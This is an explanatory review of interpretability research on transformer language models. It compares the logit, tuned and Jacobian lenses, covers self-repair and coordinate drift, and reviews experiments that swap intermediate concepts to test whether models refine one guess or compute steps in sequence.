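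Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score and its replacement adds nothing. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families, particularly for heads in later layers. It was incomplete on average, but for individual tokens it ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's original contribution.

Some of this repair needs no response from any later layer. The final normalization divides the stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers the factor to S′ and raises all the remaining contributions:

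change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 15 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalization alone would account for nearly all the repair in the example above. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

In a second mechanism, later neurons normally cancel part of what the head adds. If a head adds x to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The calculation counts the other 0.7x as self-repair, although no component has corrected anything.

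The opposition between neighbouring layers could produce the same effect. Patrawala and colleagues tested this opposition by scaling one layer's update in the next layer's input, from zero to twice its normal size. The larger the update, the more the next layer opposed it. Independent contributions wouldn't change with the update's size, so pure averaging doesn't fit these layers. When the researchers removed the update entirely, the next layer not only stopped opposing it but also produced an update that pointed partly in the same direction, especially early in the network.

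The next layer also responded selectively, completely reversing some directions within a typical update and amplifying others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, a layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. They did not test this explanation.

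Backup heads, which take over when an experimenter removes other heads, come closest to refinement. When a model should complete a sentence with a particular person's name, some heads usually copy the name, and backup heads in later layers copy it if those heads are removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a signal in the residual stream marks the task as unfinished and that the usual heads remove this signal. When they gave the backup heads the vector that the usual heads receive, the backup heads started copying names. They also found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input.

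These heads respond to whether a job remains undone, but doing a job once, with a spare available, is different from improving an estimate layer by layer. A network could also have a spare for each step of a serial computation, so self-repair is good evidence of redundancy but only weak evidence of refinement. Rushing and Nanda noticed that self-repair seemed to be absent for induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. They also caution that removing a component can put a network in a state that no input would produce, so some apparent repairs may be side effects of the removal.

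### An early guess or a default?

Gupta and colleagues call their overall account "guess-then-refine". They used tuned lenses to track four models' next-token predictions, layer by layer, on passages from Wikipedia. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third of final predictions. By the final layer, a different token ranked first in roughly 80% of those cases. Gupta and colleagues describe these early predictions as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has gathered much context.

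A tuned lens could give similar readings from a vector with no useful information in it. The lens is trained to match the model's final output, and if the vector doesn't help predict that output, the lens can match it best by giving the average output. If "the" has an average probability of 5% and every other token has less, such a lens will rank "the" first every time. The frequent word would then come from the lens and not the vector, so the later layers would have no guess to improve.

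Gupta and colleagues checked the lens for bias in two ways. First, they found that the average probability it gave each token was close to the model's final average. This rules out a lens that exaggerates common words, but a well-trained lens would pass the same check even if the vectors carried no information. Second, they trained a lens with "the" weighted a thousand times less, and "the" was still the second most common early reading. This result is harder to explain as the lens defaulting to common words. Defaulting might still produce it if the unembedding treats common words similarly, because a correction the lens learned for other common words would then raise "the" as well.

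The early readings contain more than a constant default. Lombardo and colleagues report that at the first layer, their lenses already ranked the model's eventual choice first in about 20% to 33% of cases (the figure varies within the paper). Always choosing "the", which makes up 4–5% of text, would do much worse.

The extra information may be little more than the current word. Lys and colleagues found that early vectors still decode to the input word, and a trained lens could learn which words usually follow it. This would also fit Gupta and colleagues' results for three-token factual answers, such as "New York City". In Pythia 6.9B, the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around 20, and the third around 12. "City" is easy to predict from "York". The early reading can therefore be a reasonable estimate even if the lens, rather than the model, turned the current word into a prediction.

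Gupta and colleagues also found that determiners such as "the" first reached the top of the ranking around layer 5, while nouns and verbs did so closer to layer 20. They conclude that easy words need less depth. But if the lens favours common words by default, it will be right early whenever the answer is one. Liu and colleagues found that almost every token's vector kept turning by similar amounts through the middle layers, so a correct early reading doesn't mean that the model has finished processing that token.

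In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-2 XL to supply the last word of 330 English idioms and applied the logit lens after every layer. The median loss on the correct word fell almost continuously, even for idioms that the model eventually got wrong. Refinement would produce this fall, but the loss would also fall if later layers ignored an uninformed default prediction and built a better one from the context.

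The more important question is whether later layers use the early guess. In the multiple-choice experiment, the model recovered the right kind of answer after an early swap, presumably by drawing on the rest of the prompt. Later layers may have overwritten the guess, but an error-correcting process would recover too. The swap may also have changed little, because the early vectors may have been similar if both prompts ended in the same words. A more direct experiment would push an early vector from one common word towards another and measure whether the final probabilities shift the same way. If they did, the later layers would be building on the guess. If the probabilities didn't change, the later layers would be overwriting the guess or correcting it completely.

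## What do the logit lens and the tuned lens assume, and where do they break?

The evidence that language models start from an early guess depends heavily on lenses, which turn a middle-layer vector into a ranked list of words. This requires assumptions about how the vector stores information. If they fail, the list can change while the model's answer stays the same, or show the answer before the model has computed it.

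### What the logit lens showed in GPT-2

In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist plotted the logit lens's top word at every second layer of GPT-2 and then checked where the model's final prediction ranked. It was often near the top by the middle layers, even when another word was still first. The post also compared each reading with the final output using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. This divergence shrank smoothly towards zero after the first layer.

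We would expect this kind of steady approach if the network refines its answer, and the reading after the first layer seemed to strengthen the case further. It already looked more like the final output, 47 layers later, than like the input. nostalgebraist had expected early readings to resemble the input word and late ones to resemble the output, with a gradual switch in between. To explain the result, nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 turns each input word into a prediction almost immediately and improves it over the remaining layers.

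Part of that jump came from the choice of measure, since KL divergence isn't a true distance. The jump was far smaller when nostalgebraist measured the divergence from the input instead, as two commenters had suggested. The input word often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 tokens, so GPT-2 had not discarded it as completely as it appeared in the first plots.

### What the logit lens takes for granted

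The logit lens treats everything that later layers add as zero. In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues show what this leaves out by writing the output step as a Taylor series around h_l. The logit lens keeps only the first term, the value at h_l, and drops every term that involves the difference between h_l and the final vector. It therefore estimates the final output reliably only when the remaining updates have little effect on it.

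Most people who use the logit lens want to know the model's answer at layer l. The lens can show this only if the layer uses the same format as the unembedding, which residual connections don't guarantee. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that only the last layers have to match the unembedding. Coordinate drift occurs when the direction for a concept changes from layer to layer.

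A vector of two numbers can show the problem. Suppose the unembedding scores word A by the first number and word B by the second, but an early layer stores A as (0, 1). The next few layers use the same convention as that layer, so the network works correctly. The logit lens, though, scores A at 0 and B at 1, which the softmax turns into a 73% probability for B. A later layer then adds (1, −1), so the vector becomes (1, 0) and the lens gives A 73%. A plot of the readings would show the prediction switching from B to A, although the network represented A throughout and every update was additive.

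A network that first guessed B and then switched to A could produce the same vectors. We can't tell the two cases apart from one input, but we might from many. If the early vector (0, 1) always leads to A, coordinate drift is a good explanation. If it usually leads to B, and to A only when the context favours A, the early layer probably encoded a guess of B.

The same difficulty arises in real readings. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama models as they translated words, for example from French to Chinese. The English equivalent often became likely in the middle layers, and the Chinese word overtook it near the end. The study left out words that began with the same token as their English versions, so shared spelling can't explain this. The models may have translated through English, or they may have stored a meaning common to all the languages along a direction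 that happens to lie closer to the English word. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* suggests that English words may have longer unembedding vectors, which would bring them to the top of a ranking more often and could explain similar results from a different lens.

The logit lens also applies the model's final normalization to vectors from layers it was not trained for. Suppose a vector has a third number that doesn't directly affect either word's score. For (2, 1, 0), dividing by the root mean square of the numbers gives A a score of 1.55 and B a score of 0.77, so A has a probability of 68%. For (2, 1, 100), normalization shrinks both scores almost to zero, and A's probability is 50.4%. If a late layer removes the 100, the lens's probability for A rises from 50.4% to 68%, even though the first two numbers stayed the same. Belrose and colleagues found such outliers in Pythia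 12B, where layer 4 introduces two dimensions that vary so much that they dominate the statistics of the whole vector.

Finally, the lens can only show information that can be expressed as scores for single tokens. If a model computes "twenty-two" as an intermediate step but its vocabulary has a separate token for each digit, no single score corresponds to that number. The lens can also miss information that the model holds at a different position in the text. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text about the meanings of "plasma" in which the second sentence reuses a phrase from the first, which makes the word easy to predict the second time. GPT-2 did predict it, but the word ranked low until the last few layers. At the first "plasma", the word stayed unusually high in the ranking. The model had probably stored it there and retrieved it in the late layers.

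### Models on which the logit lens fails

The logit lens worked much less well on GPT-Neo, a family of models similar to GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist tried to fix this by running the middle-layer vector through the model's last layer before the unembedding, which helped only partly. When Belrose and colleagues tested one passage in GPT-Neo 2.7B, even this extended lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token, which is rarely a sensible guess at the next word.

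Belrose and colleagues also measured bias, a lens's tendency to give some words too much or too little probability on average over a large body of text. They compared the lens's average prediction with the model's average output. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

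Such a large bias makes it hard to treat the logit lens's readings as a belief that changes with new evidence. If a forecaster knows that their forecast for rain will rise on average from 5% to 20% by the evening, they should already forecast 20%. Rational beliefs shouldn't change in a predictable direction, but the lens's readings move predictably towards the words to which it gives too little probability in earlier layers.

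The problem persists in newer models. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applied the logit lens to five kinds of question in Gemma 2 2B, including arithmetic, geography and opposites. The lens never ranked the correct answer first in layers 0 to 15 of the 26-layer model, and the answers emerged abruptly between layers 18 and 24. For geography, the lens was right 28% of the time at its best layer, although the model itself answered 60% of the questions correctly.

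Even so, when the lens does find an answer, its reading helps predict how easily the model can be steered. Billa compared the readings with the effects of steering, using the average difference between vectors for one answer and vectors for other answers. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the pairs the lens read best were also the easiest to steer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. The lens also helped predict which layers to steer, but this result is weaker because both readings and steering improve with depth. Controlling for depth reduced the correlation across layers to about 0.51.

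These results support the logit lens mainly in late layers, where an added vector has few layers left to pass through. A blank reading is less informative, because steering middle layers gave mixed results. Steering Gemma's middle layer had no effect on the factual answers that the lens missed there, but Billa could change whether a small Llama model refused requests by steering the model's middle layer.

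The way a tool displays the lens's output can also mislead. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes a tool that applies the logit lens to models as large as Llama 3.1 70B. To save memory, the tool keeps only the highest-scoring words and computes probabilities over those. If it keeps five words that each have a true probability of 1%, it shows 20% for each, which makes a widely spread distribution look concentrated on a few words.

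### How the tuned lens corrects the reading

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to remove both drift and bias. It applies a learned correction to the vector before the logit lens:

tuned lens(h_l) = logit lens(A_l · h_l + b_l)

If the later layers add roughly the same thing to every vector, the logit lens leaves it out, but the constant vector b_l can add it. The matrix A_l can rotate, stretch and mix directions. In the two-word example, a matrix that swaps the two numbers turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), so the lens gives A from the start and no longer shows a false change of answer.

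Each layer has its own A_l and b_l, while the model and its unembedding stay fixed. Training minimises the average KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's reading. Because the target is the model's output rather than the word that actually came next, the lens also has to reproduce the model's mistakes. Belrose and colleagues started every lens with no correction and trained it on roughly 66 million tokens.

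The tuned lens had lower perplexity and much less bias than the logit lens across the tested models, which had up to 20 billion parameters. It also produced plausible predictions in the early layers of GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed. In the Pythia models, its perplexity fell steadily from layer to layer. Its readings also varied less between separately trained models, so some of the differences the logit lens had shown between models were probably differences in format.

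Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on one layer of Pythia 12B and tested it on another. Moving a lens to a nearby layer usually raised its perplexity only modestly, and longer moves tended to raise it more. Lenses also transferred worse between layers with less similar covariance matrices, which record which numbers in a vector vary together (the rank correlation was −0.78). The format therefore changes gradually across Pythia's layers.

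A lens trained on one model can also work on a version of that model that has been trained further. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, which is LLaMA 13B trained further on conversations. On ordinary text, the LLaMA lens was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse than one trained on Vicuna. On a set of conversations, they found no significant difference between the two. The extra training evidently changed the format very little.

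### When the lens looks up the answer

Training on final outputs creates the opposite problem. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* uses the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". A model might identify France in its middle layers and look up Paris later. Suppose a middle vector contains "France" and nothing else that helps predict the output. Suppose also that, over all the training text where this happens, the model's final outputs average 30% for "Paris", 10% for "France" and less for every other word.

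The lens matches these final outputs best by giving their average, so a perfectly trained lens gives "Paris" 30% and ranks it first. It does this before any layer has looked up the capital, because it has learned that "France" in the middle of this network often leads to "Paris" at the end.

A tuned lens can learn to do some of the later layers' work even though its correction is a linear map. If the layer stores France and Japan along different directions, one matrix can send the first to the unembedding direction for "Paris" and the second to the one for "Tokyo". With vectors of several thousand numbers, the same matrix can do this for many such pairs. Belrose and colleagues argue that training the lens to match the model's own output doesn't reward it for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. That is true of the model as a whole, but the final output also contains what the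 later layers computed, and training rewards the lens for learning that too.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose layers it numbers from 0 to 100. For one question, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared in some of its lists, but below words that suited the final answer. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments below layer 58, then "Mars", and then "red".

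The paper then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The tuned lens predicted the model's output better than any other lens at every depth, but it recovered fewer intermediate concepts than the logit lens. It recovered almost none in two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break, so training a lens to predict the next token did little to make it rank the intermediate concept highly.

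In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's matrix was close to one that leaves the vector unchanged, and removing the constant b_l made its readings almost identical to the logit lens's. The improvement over the logit lens therefore came almost entirely from a constant that is the same for every text, so it can't be evidence of an early guess about any particular text. The paper concludes that the lens ignores its input at these depths, which is slightly too strong because the vector still passes through and can affect the reading.

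More flexible methods are even more likely to compute the answer themselves. Billa trained a small nonlinear network to correct Gemma's vectors, using the right answers as targets. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," it was right more than 90% of the time by layer 5, while the logit lens found nothing until layer 18. Billa infers that the answer was already present in a nonlinear form. But the small network could have learned that Thursday follows Wednesday, in which case the vector needed to contain only "Wednesday". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, warns that a sufficiently complex classifier can show that an answer is computable from a vector without showing that the vector contains it.

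### Can a smooth curve be evidence of refinement?

The tuned lens's loss falls smoothly with depth, but this doesn't by itself show that the model updates a prediction layer by layer, which is how Belrose and colleagues describe the readings. The lens at each layer is the best affine substitute (a linear map plus a constant) that training can find for all the layers above it. Later lenses have fewer layers to replace, so their task is usually easier. The loss would also fall in a network that first identifies France and then looks up Paris, or in an image network that goes from edges to eyes to faces, since a classifier does better with faces than with edges. Each layer's lens is trained separately, so the loss can fall even if the layers don't share a format.

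The result isn't completely guaranteed, however. Suppose a vector stores two numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the answer depends on whether their product is positive. No affine map can predict the product better than chance, so the lens's loss would stay at chance level until some layer multiplied the numbers, then drop suddenly. A smooth curve for a single input therefore shows that the useful information did not stay hidden from affine maps until the end.

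Published curves usually average over many tokens, and this alone can make them smooth. If each layer of a ten-layer network cut the loss on a different tenth of the tokens from 5 to 0, the average loss would fall by 0.5 per layer, even though no token's prediction improved gradually.

The low bias of the tuned lens is also partly a result of its training. Suppose a network always ranks B first at an early layer and A first at a later one. The logit lens would show the switch, but the tuned lens would learn that the early vector leads to A and rank A first at both layers, hiding the change. Rational beliefs don't move in predictable directions, but a network's intermediate states can. A lens that removes every predictable movement may therefore make the network look more like a rational forecaster than it is.

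A trained lens might use information that the model does not use, so Belrose and colleagues tested for this. They first found the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most. To remove a direction, they set the vector's component along it to its average value. They then removed the same directions from the model's own vector and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

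For the second test, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer of Pythia 160M and replaced the vector's content along them with content from an unrelated text. They then compared the change in the lens's probabilities with the change in the model's final output probabilities. The two changes were more alike in later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

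These experiments are good evidence that the tuned lens relies on information that the model uses, but they can't show that this information is a guess at the answer. In the champagne example, replacing "France" with "Japan" changes both the lens's reading and the model's answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo". The model's answer changes because the later layers convert the country into its capital. The lens would therefore pass both tests perfectly even though the vector contains only a country.

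Other results show that the tuned lens does more than repeat the final answer. Belrose and colleagues gave models classification tasks with deliberately wrong examples in the prompt. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens was more accurate at an early layer than at the last, where accuracy fell to chance. The lens had learned how vectors usually lead to outputs, so its prediction could differ from the model's output when the wrong examples changed that output. In these cases, the later layers made the answer worse instead of refining it.

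For each question, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer after which the tuned lens's top answer stopped changing. In Pythia 12B, this layer tended to be later for questions whose answers the model had settled on later in training, a measure that doesn't depend on the lens. The correlation was positive on all eleven tasks they report, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, and on eight of them it was stronger than the same correlation for the logit lens. Harder questions therefore seem to take more layers before the answer becomes readable. The model could be using the extra layers to refine its answer further or to work through more intermediate steps.

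In one respect, the logit lens's curve in GPT-2 is better evidence than the tuned lens's. The logit lens uses the same readout at every layer and isn't fitted to the middle layers, so it could easily have failed. But a gradual change in how a network represents an answer can look like gradual improvement. If a network represented answer A at every layer but rotated that representation from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in ten small steps, the logit lens would show A's probability rising smoothly from 27% to 73%.

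Applying a single tuned lens to successive layers would avoid both problems. A lens trained at layer 10 fits that layer's format, so drift after that layer should generally make its predictions worse. Any lookup the lens performs also stays the same. If its loss kept falling at layers 11, 12 and 13, the improvement would have to come mainly from the vectors themselves. Belrose and colleagues measured only small rises in perplexity when they moved lenses between neighbouring layers, which shows that those layers are similar enough for this test to be practical. However, if the later layers were refining the answer, perplexity should fall rather than rise slightly.

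## When does a model compute intermediate steps instead of improving one guess?

Following one answer through the layers can show whether it improves, but some questions require the model to find something else first. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model may first have to find "spider", which isn't an early guess at "eight".

Under serial composition, "spider" should appear before "eight", and replacing it with "ant" should change the answer to "six", as long as the replacement happens before the model looks up the number of legs. The order alone is weak evidence, because a model might have learned to go straight from "legs" and "webs" to "eight", and "spider" could still appear early because text about webs often mentions spiders. In that case, replacing "spider" wouldn't change the answer.

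### A lens for words the model has not said

Testing these predictions requires finding "spider" in a middle layer. The logit lens often fails on those layers, and the tuned lens tends to show the answer too soon. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. This lens relies on how the output would change if the vector changed slightly.

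A small change to the vector h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and position t can affect the final vector at that position and at every later position t′. The Jacobian describes this effect, and the lens uses its average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the vector one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

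Later positions matter because a model may store a concept well before using it. At "webs", the next word is "is", so a lens based only on the next word is unlikely to show "spider".

The averaging helps keep the Jacobian lens from looking up the answer itself. Suppose f is 1 when a vector contains "France" and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 when the text asks for a capital and 0 otherwise. A later neuron raises the score of "Paris" by ReLU(f + c − 1.5), so it is active only when both are 1. Suppose "France" is present at one position in 1,000, and the text asks for a capital at 30% of those positions. A tiny increase in f raises the score of "Paris" only where the neuron is already active, so the average effect of f on "Paris" is only 0.0003. If f also raises the score of the word "France" by 0.1 in every context, the Jacobian lens ranks "France" far above "Paris". A lens trained on final outputs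 learns instead that "Paris" follows in 30% of the cases where "France" is present.

This protection fails if the later layers do the same lookup in every context. For example, if they always turned a country into its capital, the average Jacobian would include that step, and the lens would show "Paris" for a vector that contained only "France".

### Replacing the spider with an ant

When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the spider question, the Jacobian lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. *J-Space* found a similar order in Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer open model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" ranked higher. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26 and "eight"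 at layer 29.

The Jacobian lens also gives each word a direction in the residual stream, which makes a swap possible. Put the directions for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix V, and let V⁺ be its pseudoinverse, which finds how much of each direction best accounts for the vector. The swap is

c = V⁺h, new h = h + V(c_swapped − c)

If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the new vector contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". The part of h outside these two directions stays the same. After this swap, Sonnet's answer changed from 8 to 6.

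Gurnee and colleagues then tried 50 two-step factual questions, replacing each intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other swaps may have failed because the model reached its answer without the intermediate, or because the word's direction captured too little of the concept.

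In Sonnet, swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which supports a lookup between them. Without a lookup, swapping out "spider" could still change the answer if its direction overlapped with the one for "eight", because the swap would put in some "six". But it should then start to work at the same depth as swapping "eight" for "six" directly.

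The researchers also built a vector for each intermediate without using the lens. They averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied the same concept in different ways, then subtracted the average over all concepts. They split the result into a part that 25 Jacobian-lens directions could reconstruct and a remainder. The reconstructed part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers held the concept's Jacobian-lens coordinates at their original values. So the small part of the vector that the lens directions can reconstruct has most of the effect on these answers.

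Evidence for hidden intermediate steps also comes from work that didn't use this lens. Gurnee and colleagues note that Li and colleagues had already used the logit lens to find the intermediate entity of a two-step question in the middle layers, and had changed the answer by altering the vector along the directions they found. *J-Space* reports that an earlier Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced hidden multi-step reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

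### The same number in two places

Arithmetic allows a more demanding test because it can involve several steps in a known order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", and it correctly answered 49. At the last position in the prompt, 21 reached the top of the Jacobian lens's ranking around layer 71 of 100. The next result, 42, followed about eight layers later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers.

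They checked the order without using the lens. To change an intermediate result, they took the model's average vector over many prompts with a different value, subtracted the average over prompts with the true value, and added the difference to the stream at one layer. Changing 21 altered the answer when they did it around layer 71, but not earlier or later. Changing 42 worked around layer 79, and changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. A later change to 21 should fail if the model has already used it. It is less clear why earlier changes fail, since the stream carries an added vector forward. The model may have overwritten the vector when it computed the sum, or stored the number in a different format at those layers.

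The clearest evidence that a model can compute intermediate steps instead of improving one guess comes from Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced the intermediate number 21 with 63, the model's top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. When they replaced the intermediate number 42 with 63, it became 70, which is 63 + 7. If 21 and 42 were guesses at the final answer, both replacements should have pushed the answer towards 63.

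Swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, so the model apparently computed the first sum in a form the lens doesn't capture. It also seems to have treated "* 2" as one operation, because "doubled" appeared as a separate concept, and replacing it with "tripled" changed the answer to 70.

Some intermediate steps represent words that the model will write later. After "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet represented "fight" as the end of the next line before writing "Prepared to face the coming fight." When researchers replaced that representation with one for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", so the representation can't have been just a guess at the next word.

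### Where the intermediate concepts appear

In Sonnet, the Jacobian lens's readings are mostly noise until about layer 38. Intermediate concepts appear from there to about layer 92, after which the readings mainly show the next word. Several measures change near these boundaries. Before layer 38, for example, the scores are spread over many words, and the top word usually changes from one position to the next. Gurnee and colleagues caution that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are.

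These measures all come from the lens, which may miss concepts present in early layers. The researchers therefore looked for a change near layer 38 without the lens. They replaced a country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions, using 40 sentences and 16 pairs of countries. In early layers, the vector moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold.

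A network can use both composition and refinement to reach an answer. Layers that turn an ambiguous mixture into a clear "France" are refining an intermediate concept, which later layers can use to find "Paris". Similarly, a network could refine "spider" over several layers and still need a separate step to get from "spider" to "eight", the number of legs it has.

### When a task bypasses the intermediate

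A model doesn't always use an intermediate concept that the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the swap changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked Sonnet to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings at comparable rates in both tasks.

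A model can also compute an intermediate step that the lens doesn't show, so a blank reading doesn't mean the model skipped the step. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but the lens showed no numbers for it. Numbers appeared when the researchers asked for the length. In one passage, replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same replacement didn't move the line breaks when the model was only continuing the text.

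A broader test suggests which tasks depend on these concepts. At each position, across a wide band of layers, the researchers removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions, except those for words the model was likely to say next. Accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions were nearly unaffected, and most next-word predictions on ordinary text changed much less than the answers to two-step questions. On the maths problems in GSM8K, the removal did less harm when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the results it would otherwise have had to keep in the stream.

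### Different lenses, different readings

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the Jacobian lens on the Mars question and on the six sets of prompts that had exposed the tuned lens's weakness. The table compares all three lenses.

| Lens | Correction | Reading on the Mars question | Match with the model's final output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none | fragments, then "Mars", then "red" | better than the Jacobian lens at most depths |
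| Tuned lens | trained to match the final output | "red" from layer 38 onwards | best at every depth |
| Jacobian lens | average effect on present and later outputs | "color", then "Mars", then "red" | worst through most of the network |

The Jacobian lens recovered known intermediates more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian-lens direction for an intermediate changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction found by either of the other lenses.

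### Attempts to reproduce the results

In an independent test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next word lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the Jacobian lens on more text didn't help. Leaving out the first tokens of each text greatly improved its early-layer rankings, but the logit lens still did better.

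The Jacobian lens is also weak at predicting the output in Sonnet, so this result counts less against it. Its failure to predict the next few words in GPT-2 is a bigger problem, because its definition includes effects at later positions. But the test didn't look for intermediate concepts or try to change an answer with a swap, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The result is good evidence that the Jacobian lens predicts text poorly in small models, but weak evidence about whether those models compute intermediate steps.

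*JLence*, an independent reproduction, tested Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is. In Gemma 2 9B, "Paris" reached the top of the Jacobian lens's ranking at layer 25 of 42, while the logit lens's output was noise until layer 31. "France" ranked just below "Paris" from layer 25 to layer 40. *JLence* interprets this as a step from the tower to France to Paris, but the two words appear together, so their rankings don't show which came first. The question is also a poor test of two-step recall because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a model can answer correctly without identifying France.

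The swaps were more informative. In the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 9B, replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match. We would expect such a broad effect if many later computations used the same concept. But when the question was about Germany, the same swap also changed "Berlin" to "Beijing", so it apparently replaced something closer to "European country" than to "France". Qwen 2.5 7B passed this check with Germany, while the 1.5B model failed it.

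The reproduction didn't show the separation between tasks that Gurnee and colleagues reported. In the models tested, swapping Spanish for French also made the continuation switch to French. In Gemma, removing the main Jacobian-lens directions hurt multi-step reasoning about as much as removing random ones did. The results could differ because the Claude models are probably much larger, or because the methods were not identical.

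The swaps do not always work in Claude either. Gurnee and colleagues tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101. Swaps usually failed when the original concept was only weakly present in the readings, and they did worst on questions about numbers. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring models' internal workings, gave a Qwen model the spider question and found "spiders" at the top of the lens's readings. It also warns that users can easily push smaller models too far with a swap, and gets better results by changing fewer layers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that in Huginn-0125, a looped model that repeats the same layers, the logit lens already shows the right word weakly and the Jacobian lens shows it more strongly.

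Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment on the paper, and their responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and replicated some of the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda found the evidence for intermediate steps convincing but considered whether the model might instead combine a general direction for "Frenchness" with one for "capital city" and get "Paris" without first computing "France". If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should work about equally well at the same layers. The timing in Sonnet counts against this explanation, but the two swaps were comparably effective on some prompts in the Qwen replication. Some apparent two-step answers may therefore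 involve no separate step.

Nanda also expects the lens to produce false positives, and thinks it is better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. Errors in a word's direction probably matter more in a swap than in a reading, because swapping also adds those errors to the stream. Part of the lens's advantage seems to come from using later positions, since versions restricted to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens at finding intermediates.

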